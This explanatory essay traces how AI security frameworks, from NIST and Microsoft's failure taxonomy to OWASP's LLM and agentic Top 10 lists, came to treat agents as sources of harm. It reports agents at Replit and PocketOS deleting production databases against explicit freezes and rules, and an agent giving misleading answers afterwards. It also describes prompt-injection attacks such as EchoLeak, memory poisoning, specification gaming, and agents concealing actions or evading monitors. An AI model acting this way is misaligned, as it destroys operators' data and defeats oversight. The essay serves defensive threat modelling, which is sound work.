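# How AI security standards have revised their threat models as models became agents

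## What is a threat model, and what changes when an AI model can act?

AI security frameworks describe how AI systems can suffer or cause harm, and what the people who build and run them should do about it. Governments, standards bodies, volunteer groups and AI companies all publish them. The first ones appeared around 2019 and dealt with people who attack machine-learning models, for instance by corrupting their training data or showing them doctored images. Developers have since connected language models to email accounts, code repositories and payment systems, and have let them work for hours without supervision. Such a model can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. With each new version, the frameworks' publishers have therefore had to decide whether to count the model itself as a possible source of harm.

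### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, from whom or what, and how harm could reach it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

A threat model has four parts. The asset is the thing worth protecting, such as a customer database. The threat source is the person, group or system that starts a harmful act. The route is the path from source to asset, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. A control is a measure that blocks the route or limits the damage. A different source usually requires a different control, since a lock on the server room does not stop an administrator who has the key.

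Security specialists often assume that the source of a threat is an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models "the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general manual that predates AI agents, takes a broader view. It lists hostile attacks alongside human error, failures of an organisation's own equipment or software, and disasters beyond its control. Its example is a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts and services for others. The same event, the server going offline, can result from a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

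NIST's manual tells assessors to judge how likely an attack is by considering the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. For other threats, such as accidents and power cuts, they use historical evidence and other data. In this scheme, only adversaries engage in what NIST calls threat shifting, which means noticing a safeguard and changing their timing, target or method to get around it.

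### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal. Three US bodies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define an agent in much the same way in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Since September 2026, the US administration has officially called all AI "super intelligence", or SI, whatever its ability.

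Tools let a model's output take effect outside the conversation, so a mistake can send an email or erase a file. Credentials, the passwords and digital tokens that open other systems, let the agent act with the authority of whoever issued them. A database cannot distinguish a sensible command from a mistaken one if both arrive with a valid token. Memory carries text from one session into the next, so something harmful can enter in one session and take effect days later. Agents can also use memory to leave messages. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the three agencies want testers to search for hidden stores and channels through which agents could leave notes and work together in secret.

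When an agent runs unattended for a long time, nobody is there to catch its errors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point to the US government in its *Agent Security RFI*. Agents used to finish quickly, with people meaningfully involved, but they increasingly run on their own for extended periods. The think tank added that many of the security questions are old ones, such as who gets access and who monitors the system, but that an agent has to interpret its instructions, whereas conventional software executes predefined ones.

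An agent can occupy several places in a threat model at once. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist, lists AI both as the victim of an incident and as a means of deception for an attacker. AI is an asset in the first case and a route in the second. An agent that does damage unprompted is a source, and it fits neither half of NIST's older scheme. It need not be hostile (whether a model can have "intent" is disputed), but unlike a faulty disk, it can look for weaknesses and exploit them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

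An attacker can make an agent do harm through prompt injection or a backdoor. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in what a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. An agent taken over this way is said to be hijacked. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off.

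Misalignment and specification gaming do not require such a person. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task or score while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to stop a database from raising error alerts could do so by deleting the database.

### One deletion, told five ways

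Agents have deleted databases. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes at the time. PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database, the live one that customers depend on, in April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had erased it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

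A loss of this kind can be described as coming from any of five sources, which make up the threat-source scale used in the following comparison of documents. The scale was made for this comparison, not issued by a standards body. It grades how a document describes the source of harm, not how dangerous any particular model is.

At level 1 an attacker harms the model. Suppose a company uses an agent to clear out expired records, and an outsider uploads entries crafted to make the model misclassify the whole customer database as an old test copy, so the agent deletes it. The outsider caused the error without giving the model an order, much as someone can doctor an image to make a classifier mislabel it. Input filtering helps by rejecting malformed or suspicious entries before the model reads them.

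At level 2, the attacker acts through the model. This time the outsider opens a support ticket containing a sentence that tells the agent to delete the customer database. The agent already holds the necessary credentials and obeys, so the attacker doesn't need a password. Filters are weaker against this attack because the harmful sentence is ordinary English and looks like the instructions the agent receives all day. A better control is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. If the support agent has read-only access to the database, it cannot delete it even when it tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

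In a Level 3 account, the system errs and the cause is left open. The database is gone, the log contains a delete command, and investigators find no intruder. The cause could be a bug, a careless instruction or the model's own choice of action. In-Q-Tel's *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, reproduces a 2021 scheme of this type. The scheme lists "unauthorized decisions" under unintentional failures, next to user error and data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate.

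Backups suit this level because they can restore data without anyone knowing why it was deleted, as long as the deletion cannot reach them. At PocketOS, the deletion also erased the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the company's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, attributed the loss more to the surrounding systems than to the model. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and a single command could erase the volume without confirmation. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

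At level 4, the model takes a significant action that nobody told it to take. The PocketOS incident is again an example, as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes it. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem on its own and deleted the production database, although its instructions barred destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for one. This account mentions no attacker. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the same deletion to a misinterpreted task, which by itself would rank at level 3. The level assigned to an event can therefore depend on who describes it, so the exact wording of each framework matters.

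The control for level 4 is monitoring. A monitor watches the agent's commands, compares them with the task and intervenes, but it works only if it intervenes in time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert to a human would have arrived after the data was gone. A useful monitor would have had to hold the command until someone approved it. PocketOS had a written prohibition and Lemkin had a freeze, but neither prevented the loss of the database.

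Level 5 adds concealment or resistance to oversight. For example, the agent deletes the database and then rewrites the log to show a disk failure, or switches off the alarm first. Chandler reported that after the real PocketOS deletion, the agent's own text acknowledged that it had broken its rules. But a level 5 agent's account of itself would be worthless as evidence, and so would any log it can edit. Monitoring helps if the agent cannot influence it, so the records go to storage that the agent's credentials cannot open, and the monitor runs on machines the agent cannot reach.

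Companies find this hard to do at scale. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson noted that the agencies' guidance from the same month cautions against relying on AI alone for this.

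### The documents and their force

A gap in a framework can lead to a gap in a company's defences. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to the US nonprofit MITRE, describes a process for choosing defences in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. A team diagrams its system, picks the techniques from the catalogue that could hit the critical parts, checks whether its existing tools would stop them, and then applies the remedies that the catalogue or a linked NIST list gives for each technique. A team that works this way is unlikely to adopt a control for a danger that the catalogue doesn't list.

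Six kinds of document come into the comparison.

| Kind | Who writes it | What obliges anyone to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Volunteers at OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security | Nothing in law; its influence comes from wide use |
| Attack catalogue | Researchers at MITRE and at NIST | Nothing in law; security teams use it as a shared vocabulary |
| Voluntary guidance | Government agencies, often several together | Nothing, though it shows what the authorities regard as good practice |
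| Formal standard | Expert committees at bodies such as ISO (international) and ETSI (European) | Nothing by itself; a contract, a certificate or a law can require it |
| Company policy | The AI developer | The company's own commitment, which it can usually rewrite |
| Legally backed code | For the EU's code on general-purpose AI, independent experts whom the European Commission convened | Signing is optional, but signatories use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |

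How strongly a text applies also depends on who is reading it. NIST wrote its risk-assessment manual for US federal information systems and encourages state governments and private companies to use it. The October 2026 practices are voluntary for everybody, and NIST, NSA and CISA address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say only that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

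Each document is compared on whether it names a harmful act by the model with no attacker behind it, and whether it prescribes controls for that case. Loose wording can make the first point hard to judge. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A summary by New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*, describes it as covering threats to agents and also "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". Taken alone, that phrase qualifies only for level 3, because it could also describe the behaviour of a hijacked agent.

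Mentioning a threat and recommending a control for it count as separate findings, since a document can do either without the other. A document may warn that agents sometimes destroy data unprompted but recommend only input filters, which do not prevent this. Another may require least privilege only as a defence against hijackers. Least privilege would also have limited the damage at PocketOS, where an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach from staging into production, but it counts as a control for unprompted damage only if the document links it to that threat.

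## Why did the first AI security frameworks assume a human attacker?

The first AI security frameworks took two ideas from computer security. One was a list of what to protect: confidentiality (only authorised people can see information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (its users can reach it when they need it). The other was that the harm most worth planning for comes from somebody hostile.

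US law contains the first idea but barely the second. In 2014 Congress defined an "incident" for federal agencies, and the definition remains in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020). An incident is an occurrence that endangers data or computer systems, or is about to, "without lawful authority". The danger can be to their confidentiality, integrity or availability. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or is about to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. NIST has copied this wording into several manuals, including its main catalogue of security controls.

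Nothing in this definition requires a human. The phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply to an agent, because an agent usually works with credentials that its operator gave it. A lawyer could argue that those credentials authorised the deletion of a database, or that they authorised only the assigned task. The second half of the definition largely avoids this problem because it covers violations of security policy. An agent that breaks a written rule against destructive commands has arguably violated such a policy, even if its credentials allowed the commands. The PocketOS deletion could reasonably have been called an incident if it had happened at a federal agency.

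The assumption of a human attacker comes from the vocabulary that security specialists use alongside the law. NIST's glossary first defines an *adversary* as a "person, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to, although two narrower definitions on the same page refer only to an "entity". CISA's *Explore Terms* lists the same four kinds of attacker and adds that an attacker acts "with malicious intent".

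The assumption also shaped how assessors scored risk. The tables in NIST's general risk manual list software among the things that fail through "aging, resource depletion" or other conditions beyond what they were built for. Assessors rate such failures only by how far their effects spread. The scale for intent applies only to adversaries and grades them partly by how much they worry about detection. An assessor could therefore use the tables to describe a program that crashed or a person who hid an intrusion, but not a program that hid its own actions.

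### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft staff and researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compiled the attacks on machine learning and its other failures in a single document. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts them by cause. It lists eleven intentional failures, which have "an active adversary" behind them, and six unintentional failures, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

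The second list begins with reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. Reward hacking occurs when the system collects the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Side effects come next. A 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and others gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, even though nobody has attacked the robot or told it to break the vase.

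For each attack, the list shows whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker needs to know, and whether the attacker breaks any technical rule on access. For all six unintentional failures, the list gives what is compromised as "Safety of the system".

Microsoft changed its software development process to fit the taxonomy. Its machine-learning engineers got a threat model to work through before releasing a system. Its incident responders got a standard process for classifying machine-learning vulnerabilities, and a "bug bar" rated their severity alongside that of ordinary software flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe these tools in terms of threats, attacks and vulnerabilities, and mention no equivalent tool for a system that games its reward.

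The paper classifies seven of its eleven attacks as requiring no unauthorized access. Someone who adds noise to an X-ray to change a classifier's reading submits the image just as a hospital would, so only the sender's purpose makes it an attack. Purpose also separates the paper's two stop-sign examples. The paper counts it as an intentional failure when a sticker triggers a backdoor that makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and as an unintentional failure when the wind knocks a stop sign down.

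Sorting failures by whether a human intended them worked well enough for classifiers, which only label what they receive. An agent can start a harmful act itself, and this scheme would then classify the act as a safety failure even if the agent had wrecked a company's network. Most of the attacks on Microsoft's list are at level 1 of the threat-source scale. "Reprogramming" is at level 2, where an attacker might, for instance, make a photo service's classifier solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts. The vase is a small example of level 4, but it is on the safety list, and neither list includes technical remedies.

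The division soon appeared in policy advice. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites Microsoft's taxonomy and, like it, classifies reward hacking and side effects as unintentional failures.

### An older division of labour

The split between safety, meaning accidents, and security, meaning malicious acts, is older than Microsoft's work. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds it in aviation, chemistry, power grids and nuclear energy. Nuclear negotiators dealt with the two separately, and each field developed its own laws and ways of sharing information. AI research funding was divided in the same way. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on defending systems "against adversaries" from a programme on safe learning systems, while the Pentagon's research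 agency, DARPA, ran a separate programme on such defences.

According to Qi and colleagues, AI safety protects the world from the system and deals largely with accidents, while AI security protects the system from malicious outsiders and deals largely with deliberate attacks. They place "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among the long-term concerns of safety.

Safety and security differ in what is harmed and in whether an attacker is involved, and these two criteria usually lead to the same classification. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety case by both, because it harms the outside world and no attacker need be involved. The criteria conflict when an agent deletes its operator's database without being attacked. The damage to an information system makes this a security case, but the absence of an attacker makes it a safety case. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) nonetheless keeps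 the older distinction, separating "unintentional system failures" from "intentional adversarial actions", and argues for keeping the boundary clear.

### Two documents of 2023

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to all kinds of AI risk. Its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

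NIST considers a system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. To keep systems safe, it recommends simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". It also advises AI developers to learn from transport and healthcare. The security entry covers adversarial examples (inputs doctored to mislead a model), poisoned training data and the theft of models or data. For these threats, NIST refers readers to its cybersecurity guidance. The same entry covers resilience, the ability to withstand "unexpected adverse events" and return to normal afterwards. NIST treats resilience as one part of security, which also includes avoiding, resisting and recovering from attacks.

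The security concerns that NIST names are at level 1. The framework as a whole reaches level 3 because it provides for a system that departs from its intended function, without specifying why. The ability to shut a system down would also help at level 4, but NIST put it under "safe", so a security team that read only the entry on security would miss it. NIST did warn that organisations cannot make a system trustworthy by addressing the characteristics one at a time.

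The other document, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, deals only with security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and agencies from 15 more countries published it in November 2023. The *Guidelines* explain what is new about AI security through "adversarial machine learning", which "enables attackers to cause unintended behaviours", and so attribute those behaviours to an attacker. Their examples include corrupted training data (level 1) and prompt injection, which is level 2 when the attacker uses the model to act.

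The guidelines stand at level 2, with a few phrases at level 3. One such phrase is "behaves unexpectedly", which appears where the agencies ask providers to consider what would follow if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". The agencies also tell providers to watch for changes in a system's behaviour, and offer intrusion and natural drift in the data as two explanations. Neither covers a model that takes a harmful step of its own accord. One passage recommends restricting what AI components can do when they "trigger actions", such as amending files, but this does not count as a control for unprompted damage because the agencies did not connect the two.

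The agencies declared tests for safety or fairness "out of scope". The omission seems deliberate, because they almost certainly knew about the safety debate. NCSC presented the guidelines as building on the UK government's AI Safety Summit, and the contributors included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The reading list includes MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which discusses rogue AI at length.

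### The case for the boundary

Assuming a human attacker was reasonable at the time because most models in use sorted data or produced text, and a person or another program had to act on the output before it could do damage. The 2023 guidelines reflect this, since their advice on restricting actions applies only "if" a provider's AI components need to take any.

The attacks on record also had human authors. Microsoft's own example was Tay, its chatbot on Twitter, which learned from its conversations until users corrupted it by feeding it bad ones. (Even this case is less tidy than it looks. Qi and colleagues use Tay to illustrate a grey area, in which ordinary users provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun.)

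Most of the other attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy were laboratory demonstrations, however, and reward hacking had plenty of those too. The taxonomy linked to what it called a "huge corpus" of AI systems gaming their goals. The fuller treatment of attacks is better explained by the higher stakes than by the amount of evidence. A program that cheated at a video game spoiled only its score. But in one experiment on a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin, researchers corrupted 8 per cent of the training data and shifted the dose by about 75 per cent for half the patients.

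A document that tried to cover everything would also have given engineers little to work with. Qi and colleagues argue that safety and security call for different skills and that it can be useful to study them separately. Their example is jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its restrictions. A security researcher can treat a jailbreak as a failure in itself and learn to prevent it before models can give more dangerous advice. Critics had dismissed jailbreaking because the bomb-making advice it produced was too naive to be dangerous. Separating the two fields also allows a fairer judgement of safety training, which reduces accidental harm even though determined attackers get around it.

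### What had no owner

A boundary of this kind works if somebody is responsible for the other side. The 2023 guidelines left that responsibility to each provider, which was supposed to run safety tests before releasing a system, but they did not cover what those tests should involve. The agencies referred readers to NCSC's *Machine learning principles* for more detail on securing machine learning, but those principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning. NCSC explained that developers build reinforcement learning systems in a fundamentally different way, and that these systems would probably need further security measures. Researchers knew reward hacking best from reinforcement learning, so a British company that followed both documents would have found no specific advice on reward hacking in either.

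Suppose that company had also used NIST's framework, and an agent with a valid token then erased its customer records. The security team would have looked for unauthorised access and found none, because the agent was using access it already had. The safety team would have asked about danger to life, health, property or the environment. Lost records might count as property damage, but advice drawn from transport and healthcare is little help with access tokens. Either team could have reduced the agent's permissions, but neither had instructions to do so for this kind of risk.

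Qi and colleagues worried that lawmakers who understood "AI safety" narrowly might write rules that left out attackers. Companies faced the opposite gap when they relied on security guidance that left out the model's own conduct.

The choice of department also affected how a company estimated the danger. Safety engineers can often work out the probability of an accident from past failures, whereas security engineers plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues explain that a fault that occurs by chance once in a million runs can occur every time if an attacker controls what leads to it. An agent can also make a rare fault likely by trying one way after another to get past an obstacle. A company that treated the agent's failures as accidents would have used the one-in-a-million figure.

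## How did OWASP's risk lists get from excessive agency to rogue agents?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes short rankings of the weaknesses software developers should fix first. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), including chatbots and most agents. The 2023 edition included "excessive agency", a risk that OWASP defined without settling why a model might misbehave. The entry therefore gave security teams a reason to cut an agent's permissions whatever the cause of its mistakes. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose last entry, "rogue agents", covers agents that turn harmful themselves.

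### How OWASP makes its lists

Many of the volunteers who write the lists work for companies that sell security products. Practitioners vote on which risks belong at the top of the LLM list, and until 2026 nobody checked their vote against a large record of incidents. A change in an entry's rank between the first two editions is therefore evidence of what specialists worried about, but only weak evidence of how often the harm occurred.

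For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The agentic list went through a broad review. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), describes hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security*, slides that the list's co-lead prepared a month after its release (Sotiropoulos, 2026), also lists NCSC, Airbus and JPMorgan among those consulted.

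### Excessive agency in 2023

Excessive agency entered OWASP's LLM list in eighth place, as *LLM08*. A model's agency is its ability to act on other systems, which a developer gives it by connecting it to tools. *LLM08* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected/ambiguous outputs from an LLM".

The definition applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and OWASP listed five possible causes. Two of them, prompt injection and a malicious plugin (an add-on that gives the model a tool), involve an attacker. The other three, which don't involve an attacker, are hallucination (the model makes something up), a harmless but badly written prompt, and a model that performs poorly.

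OWASP traced the damage to developers granting agents excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might install a plugin that can also change and delete them. Excessive permissions give a tool more access to other systems than it needs. A tool meant only to read a database may log in with an account that can also insert, alter and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that nothing checks a high-impact action before it happens, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

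The PocketOS deletion combined two of these. The agent had excessive permissions because its access token was broad, and excessive autonomy because the storage system required no confirmation.

Most of OWASP's remedies follow from the three causes. OWASP advises developers to remove tools the agent does not need and replace open-ended ones with narrow ones. An agent that has to save a file should get a tool that only writes files, not one that can run any command on the machine. An agent that recommends products might need to read one table in a database and should have no access to the rest. An agent acting for a user should have only that user's permissions, and a person should approve its actions.

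OWASP also told developers to let the downstream system decide whether to allow an action "rather than relying on an LLM". A database, for example, should itself check each request against the rules. This check works well against a misbehaving model because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

### A definition that leaves out the cause

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the agent deletes the customer records because they take up the most space. This is specification gaming, which is not among OWASP's five causes. The deletion is still a damaging action that followed from an unexpected output, so it falls under excessive agency. An investigator could classify it without knowing whether the agent had misread its task, obeyed a planted email or pursued an aim of its own. The same remedy would also work in all three cases, because giving the agent read-only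 access to the database would block the deletion.

OWASP listed hallucination and poor performance alongside prompt injection as causes of damage by agents, so its version of least privilege is also a control for harm that occurs without an attacker. The international guidelines of November 2023 did not connect limits on agents to such harm.

The entry remains at level 3 on the threat-source scale, where the system errs and the cause is left unspecified. OWASP called the model's misbehaviour a malfunction, which describes a hallucination better than a misaligned model that may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. The difference matters when a control blocks the system. A model that has invented a file name will usually fail because the file doesn't exist, but an agent intent on finishing its task may respond to a refusal by looking for another password, as the PocketOS agent's search for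 a way around its credential problem suggests. Limits on permissions help against such an agent only if the developer has found every way around them.

Human approval has a similar weakness. If the agent writes the description that the approver reads, it can present the deletion of live records as a routine clean-up. To catch this, the approver would need to see and understand the actual command. OWASP's advice works at level 4 when the permissions are tight enough, but it doesn't cover agents that conceal what they do.

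In the entry's only worked scenario, an attacker sends an email that tricks a personal assistant into sending spam from its owner's mailbox. The assistant only needed to read messages, but its plugin could also send them. Someone skimming the entry might have taken it as another defence against hackers.

### What changed in the 2025 edition

Excessive agency rose to sixth place in the next edition. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* keeps the three root causes and the clause about malfunction unchanged, but the wording around them puts more emphasis on attackers. The outputs that lead to damage can now be "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated", and "manipulated" implies that someone acted deliberately. OWASP also moved the possible causes into a list of "common triggers" and added a malicious or compromised peer agent in multi-agent systems. The list doesn't rule out misalignment, since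 it covers only common triggers, but OWASP did not add it.

The worked scenario is now more serious, because the malicious email makes the assistant search its owner's inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP's remedies are still a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the owner must press "send" on every message.

In 2023, OWASP advised developers to have a person approve "all actions before they are taken", but in the 2025 edition it relaxed this control to cover only "high-impact actions". The change is understandable, because an agent that makes dozens of tool calls for one task would be of little use if it had to wait for approval each time. But somebody now has to decide in advance which actions are high-impact, and an agent can do considerable damage through a series of small actions that don't require approval.

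In the 2025 entry, OWASP also classed logging, monitoring and rate limits (caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time) as measures that limit the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. They give people a chance to notice a problem before it grows. A rate limit would not have helped with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, because a single action did the damage.

### A separate list for agents

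OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a group working specifically on agents, published its first document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. It had separate entries on misaligned and deceptive behaviour and on rogue agents in multi-agent systems, so OWASP had listed misalignment as a threat ten months before it published the agentic Top 10. Other organisations quickly began using the document. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft referred to it in its work on how agents fail, and that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services cite or incorporate it.

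The three leaders presented the Top 10 as a continuation of the work on excessive agency, which they felt they had to extend now that agents could plan, act and coordinate. They released it on 9 December 2025, with a small update to the earlier threat document to keep the two consistent.

Most of the ten entries (ASI01 to ASI10) still describe attacks. In Sotiropoulos's slides, an attacker persuades an agent to treat valid records as old and delete them (ASI02, tool misuse), sends a request to a minor agent that has inherited a powerful access token (ASI03, identity and privilege abuse), or plants false facts in an agent's long-term memory, affecting its answers weeks later (ASI06, memory poisoning). Other entries cover compromised components, unsafe code, forged messages between agents and human users' misplaced trust.

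ASI08, cascading failures, covers failures whether or not an attacker caused them. In its example, an agent that watches for intrusions mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone fed it a false alert. Other defensive agents act on the false alarm and shut down parts of the network, causing an outage.

### Must a rogue agent be compromised?

Published summaries of ASI10 differ on whether an agent must be compromised to count as rogue. Auth0, which sells login software, describes rogue agents as "compromised agents that deviate from their intended scope". By that definition, someone must have tampered with the agent first, and the entry would rank no higher than level 2. The security company Aikido describes them as "compromised or misaligned", which also covers agents that go wrong by themselves.

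Sotiropoulos uses two wordings as well. A one-line summary on a slide marked "Release Candidate" refers to "compromised or malicious agents". The word "malicious" is ambiguous, because it could describe an agent that an attacker built to do harm. The slide on ASI10 is clearer, describing an agent as rogue when it becomes "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently.

In the slide on memory poisoning, Sotiropoulos applies "persistent misalignment" to an agent that keeps acting on false information from an attacker. OWASP's leaders evidently use "misaligned" for any lasting departure from what an agent is supposed to do, including one caused by an attacker.

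An agent can go rogue without an attacker. Sotiropoulos lists "repeated injections, behavioural drift, or compromised components" as ways an agent comes to deviate from its purpose, and behavioural drift is a gradual change in how the agent acts that needs no outside interference. Memory is one possible source of drift. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by changing their memory instead of retraining the model, which moves risks that once arose in a controlled training process into everyday use. An agent could pass its tests and then behave differently because of what it stores in memory during use.

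One example of a rogue agent is the Replit database deletion, which Sotiropoulos attributes to a maintenance task that the agent made up. This account involves no attacker. Aikido's examples include a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups, which is a clear case of specification gaming. Compromise is therefore only one way for an agent to go rogue, so Auth0's summary is too narrow.

ASI10 also covers more than unprompted damage. According to Sotiropoulos, a rogue agent "may evade monitoring", use tools in unexpected ways or generate new actions of its own. In Sotiropoulos's account of the Replit case, the agent gave misleading answers after the deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues made a stronger claim in the launch post, writing that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Because the entry includes concealment, it is at level 5, two levels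 above excessive agency.

This does not commit OWASP to the view that agents have hidden motives. Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks, under a heading that includes the words "not a Terminator movie", and points to an OpenAI paper on hallucination. In Sotiropoulos's summary, models hallucinate more when their developers emphasize supplying an answer. An agent trained that way might falsely report success without any plan to mislead, but the result would be much the same for a company that relied on the report.

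There was little evidence behind the entry at the time. The launch post names incidents for six of the ten entries, and the only one for ASI10 is Replit. That well-publicised case showed that the problem could occur, but not how common it was. In OWASP (2025), the press release for the list, Tal Skverer of Astrix Security praised the speed of OWASP's work but called agents in live use "still in their early stages".

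### How a rogue agent differs from a hijacked one

ASI01, agent goal hijack, is the entry closest to ASI10. It covers an agent that an attacker has steered, in Sotiropoulos's phrase, "toward someone else's objectives". The example is EchoLeak, an exploit that uses prompt injection at level 2 against Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. An attacker sends an organisation an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it follows those instructions and sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

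The boundary between ASI01 and ASI10 is somewhat blurred, because repeated injections can also cause ASI10. Aikido gives the example of an agent that keeps sending out data after a single injection. The attack belongs under ASI01, while ASI10 covers the harm the agent goes on to do without fresh instructions. When an agent drifts or games its task, there is no attack to put under ASI01.

The distinction affects which controls a company chooses. Sotiropoulos recommends defending against EchoLeak by checking the content that reaches the assistant, limiting its privileges, monitoring its use and separating duties so that no single agent can both read confidential mail and send it out. Checking the content would not have protected the Replit customer, whose agent received no malicious text.

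For rogue agents, Aikido lists strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), behavioural monitoring and kill switches that stop the agent at once. Sotiropoulos's slides give one set of mitigations for the whole list, and several suit ASI10 in particular. These include watching for drift, unexpected tool use and contact with new partners, testing agents for rogue behaviour, and containing them with rate limits and separation from one another. The slides also recommend treating odd behaviour "like insider threats", which come from people who already have legitimate access, as an agent does.

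That comparison shows what the list adds to the controls for excessive agency. For example, an agent that deletes expired records needs permission to delete. It might remove about 50 a day for three months and then 40,000 in one night. Every deletion is within its permissions, so only a monitor that compares activity with the usual pattern would flag the change.

Drift monitoring compares an agent with its own past, so it may miss an agent that was misaligned from its first day. Tests before deployment are the better defence against that. Sotiropoulos also tells companies to log everything, along with where it came from.

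### The 2026 edition and the word "actor"

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of the LLM list in August 2026, with new rankings, broader coverage and references to other frameworks, including the agentic Top 10. Excessive agency rose to third place, from eighth in the first edition and sixth in the second, but the entry still did not name misalignment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* shows that the definition and the three root causes stayed the same.

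OWASP's LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and its agentic list covers a model that is an "actor". The LLM list's excessive agency entry now refers readers to the agentic list for models of the second kind. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* says teams should use both lists when a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to execute actions.

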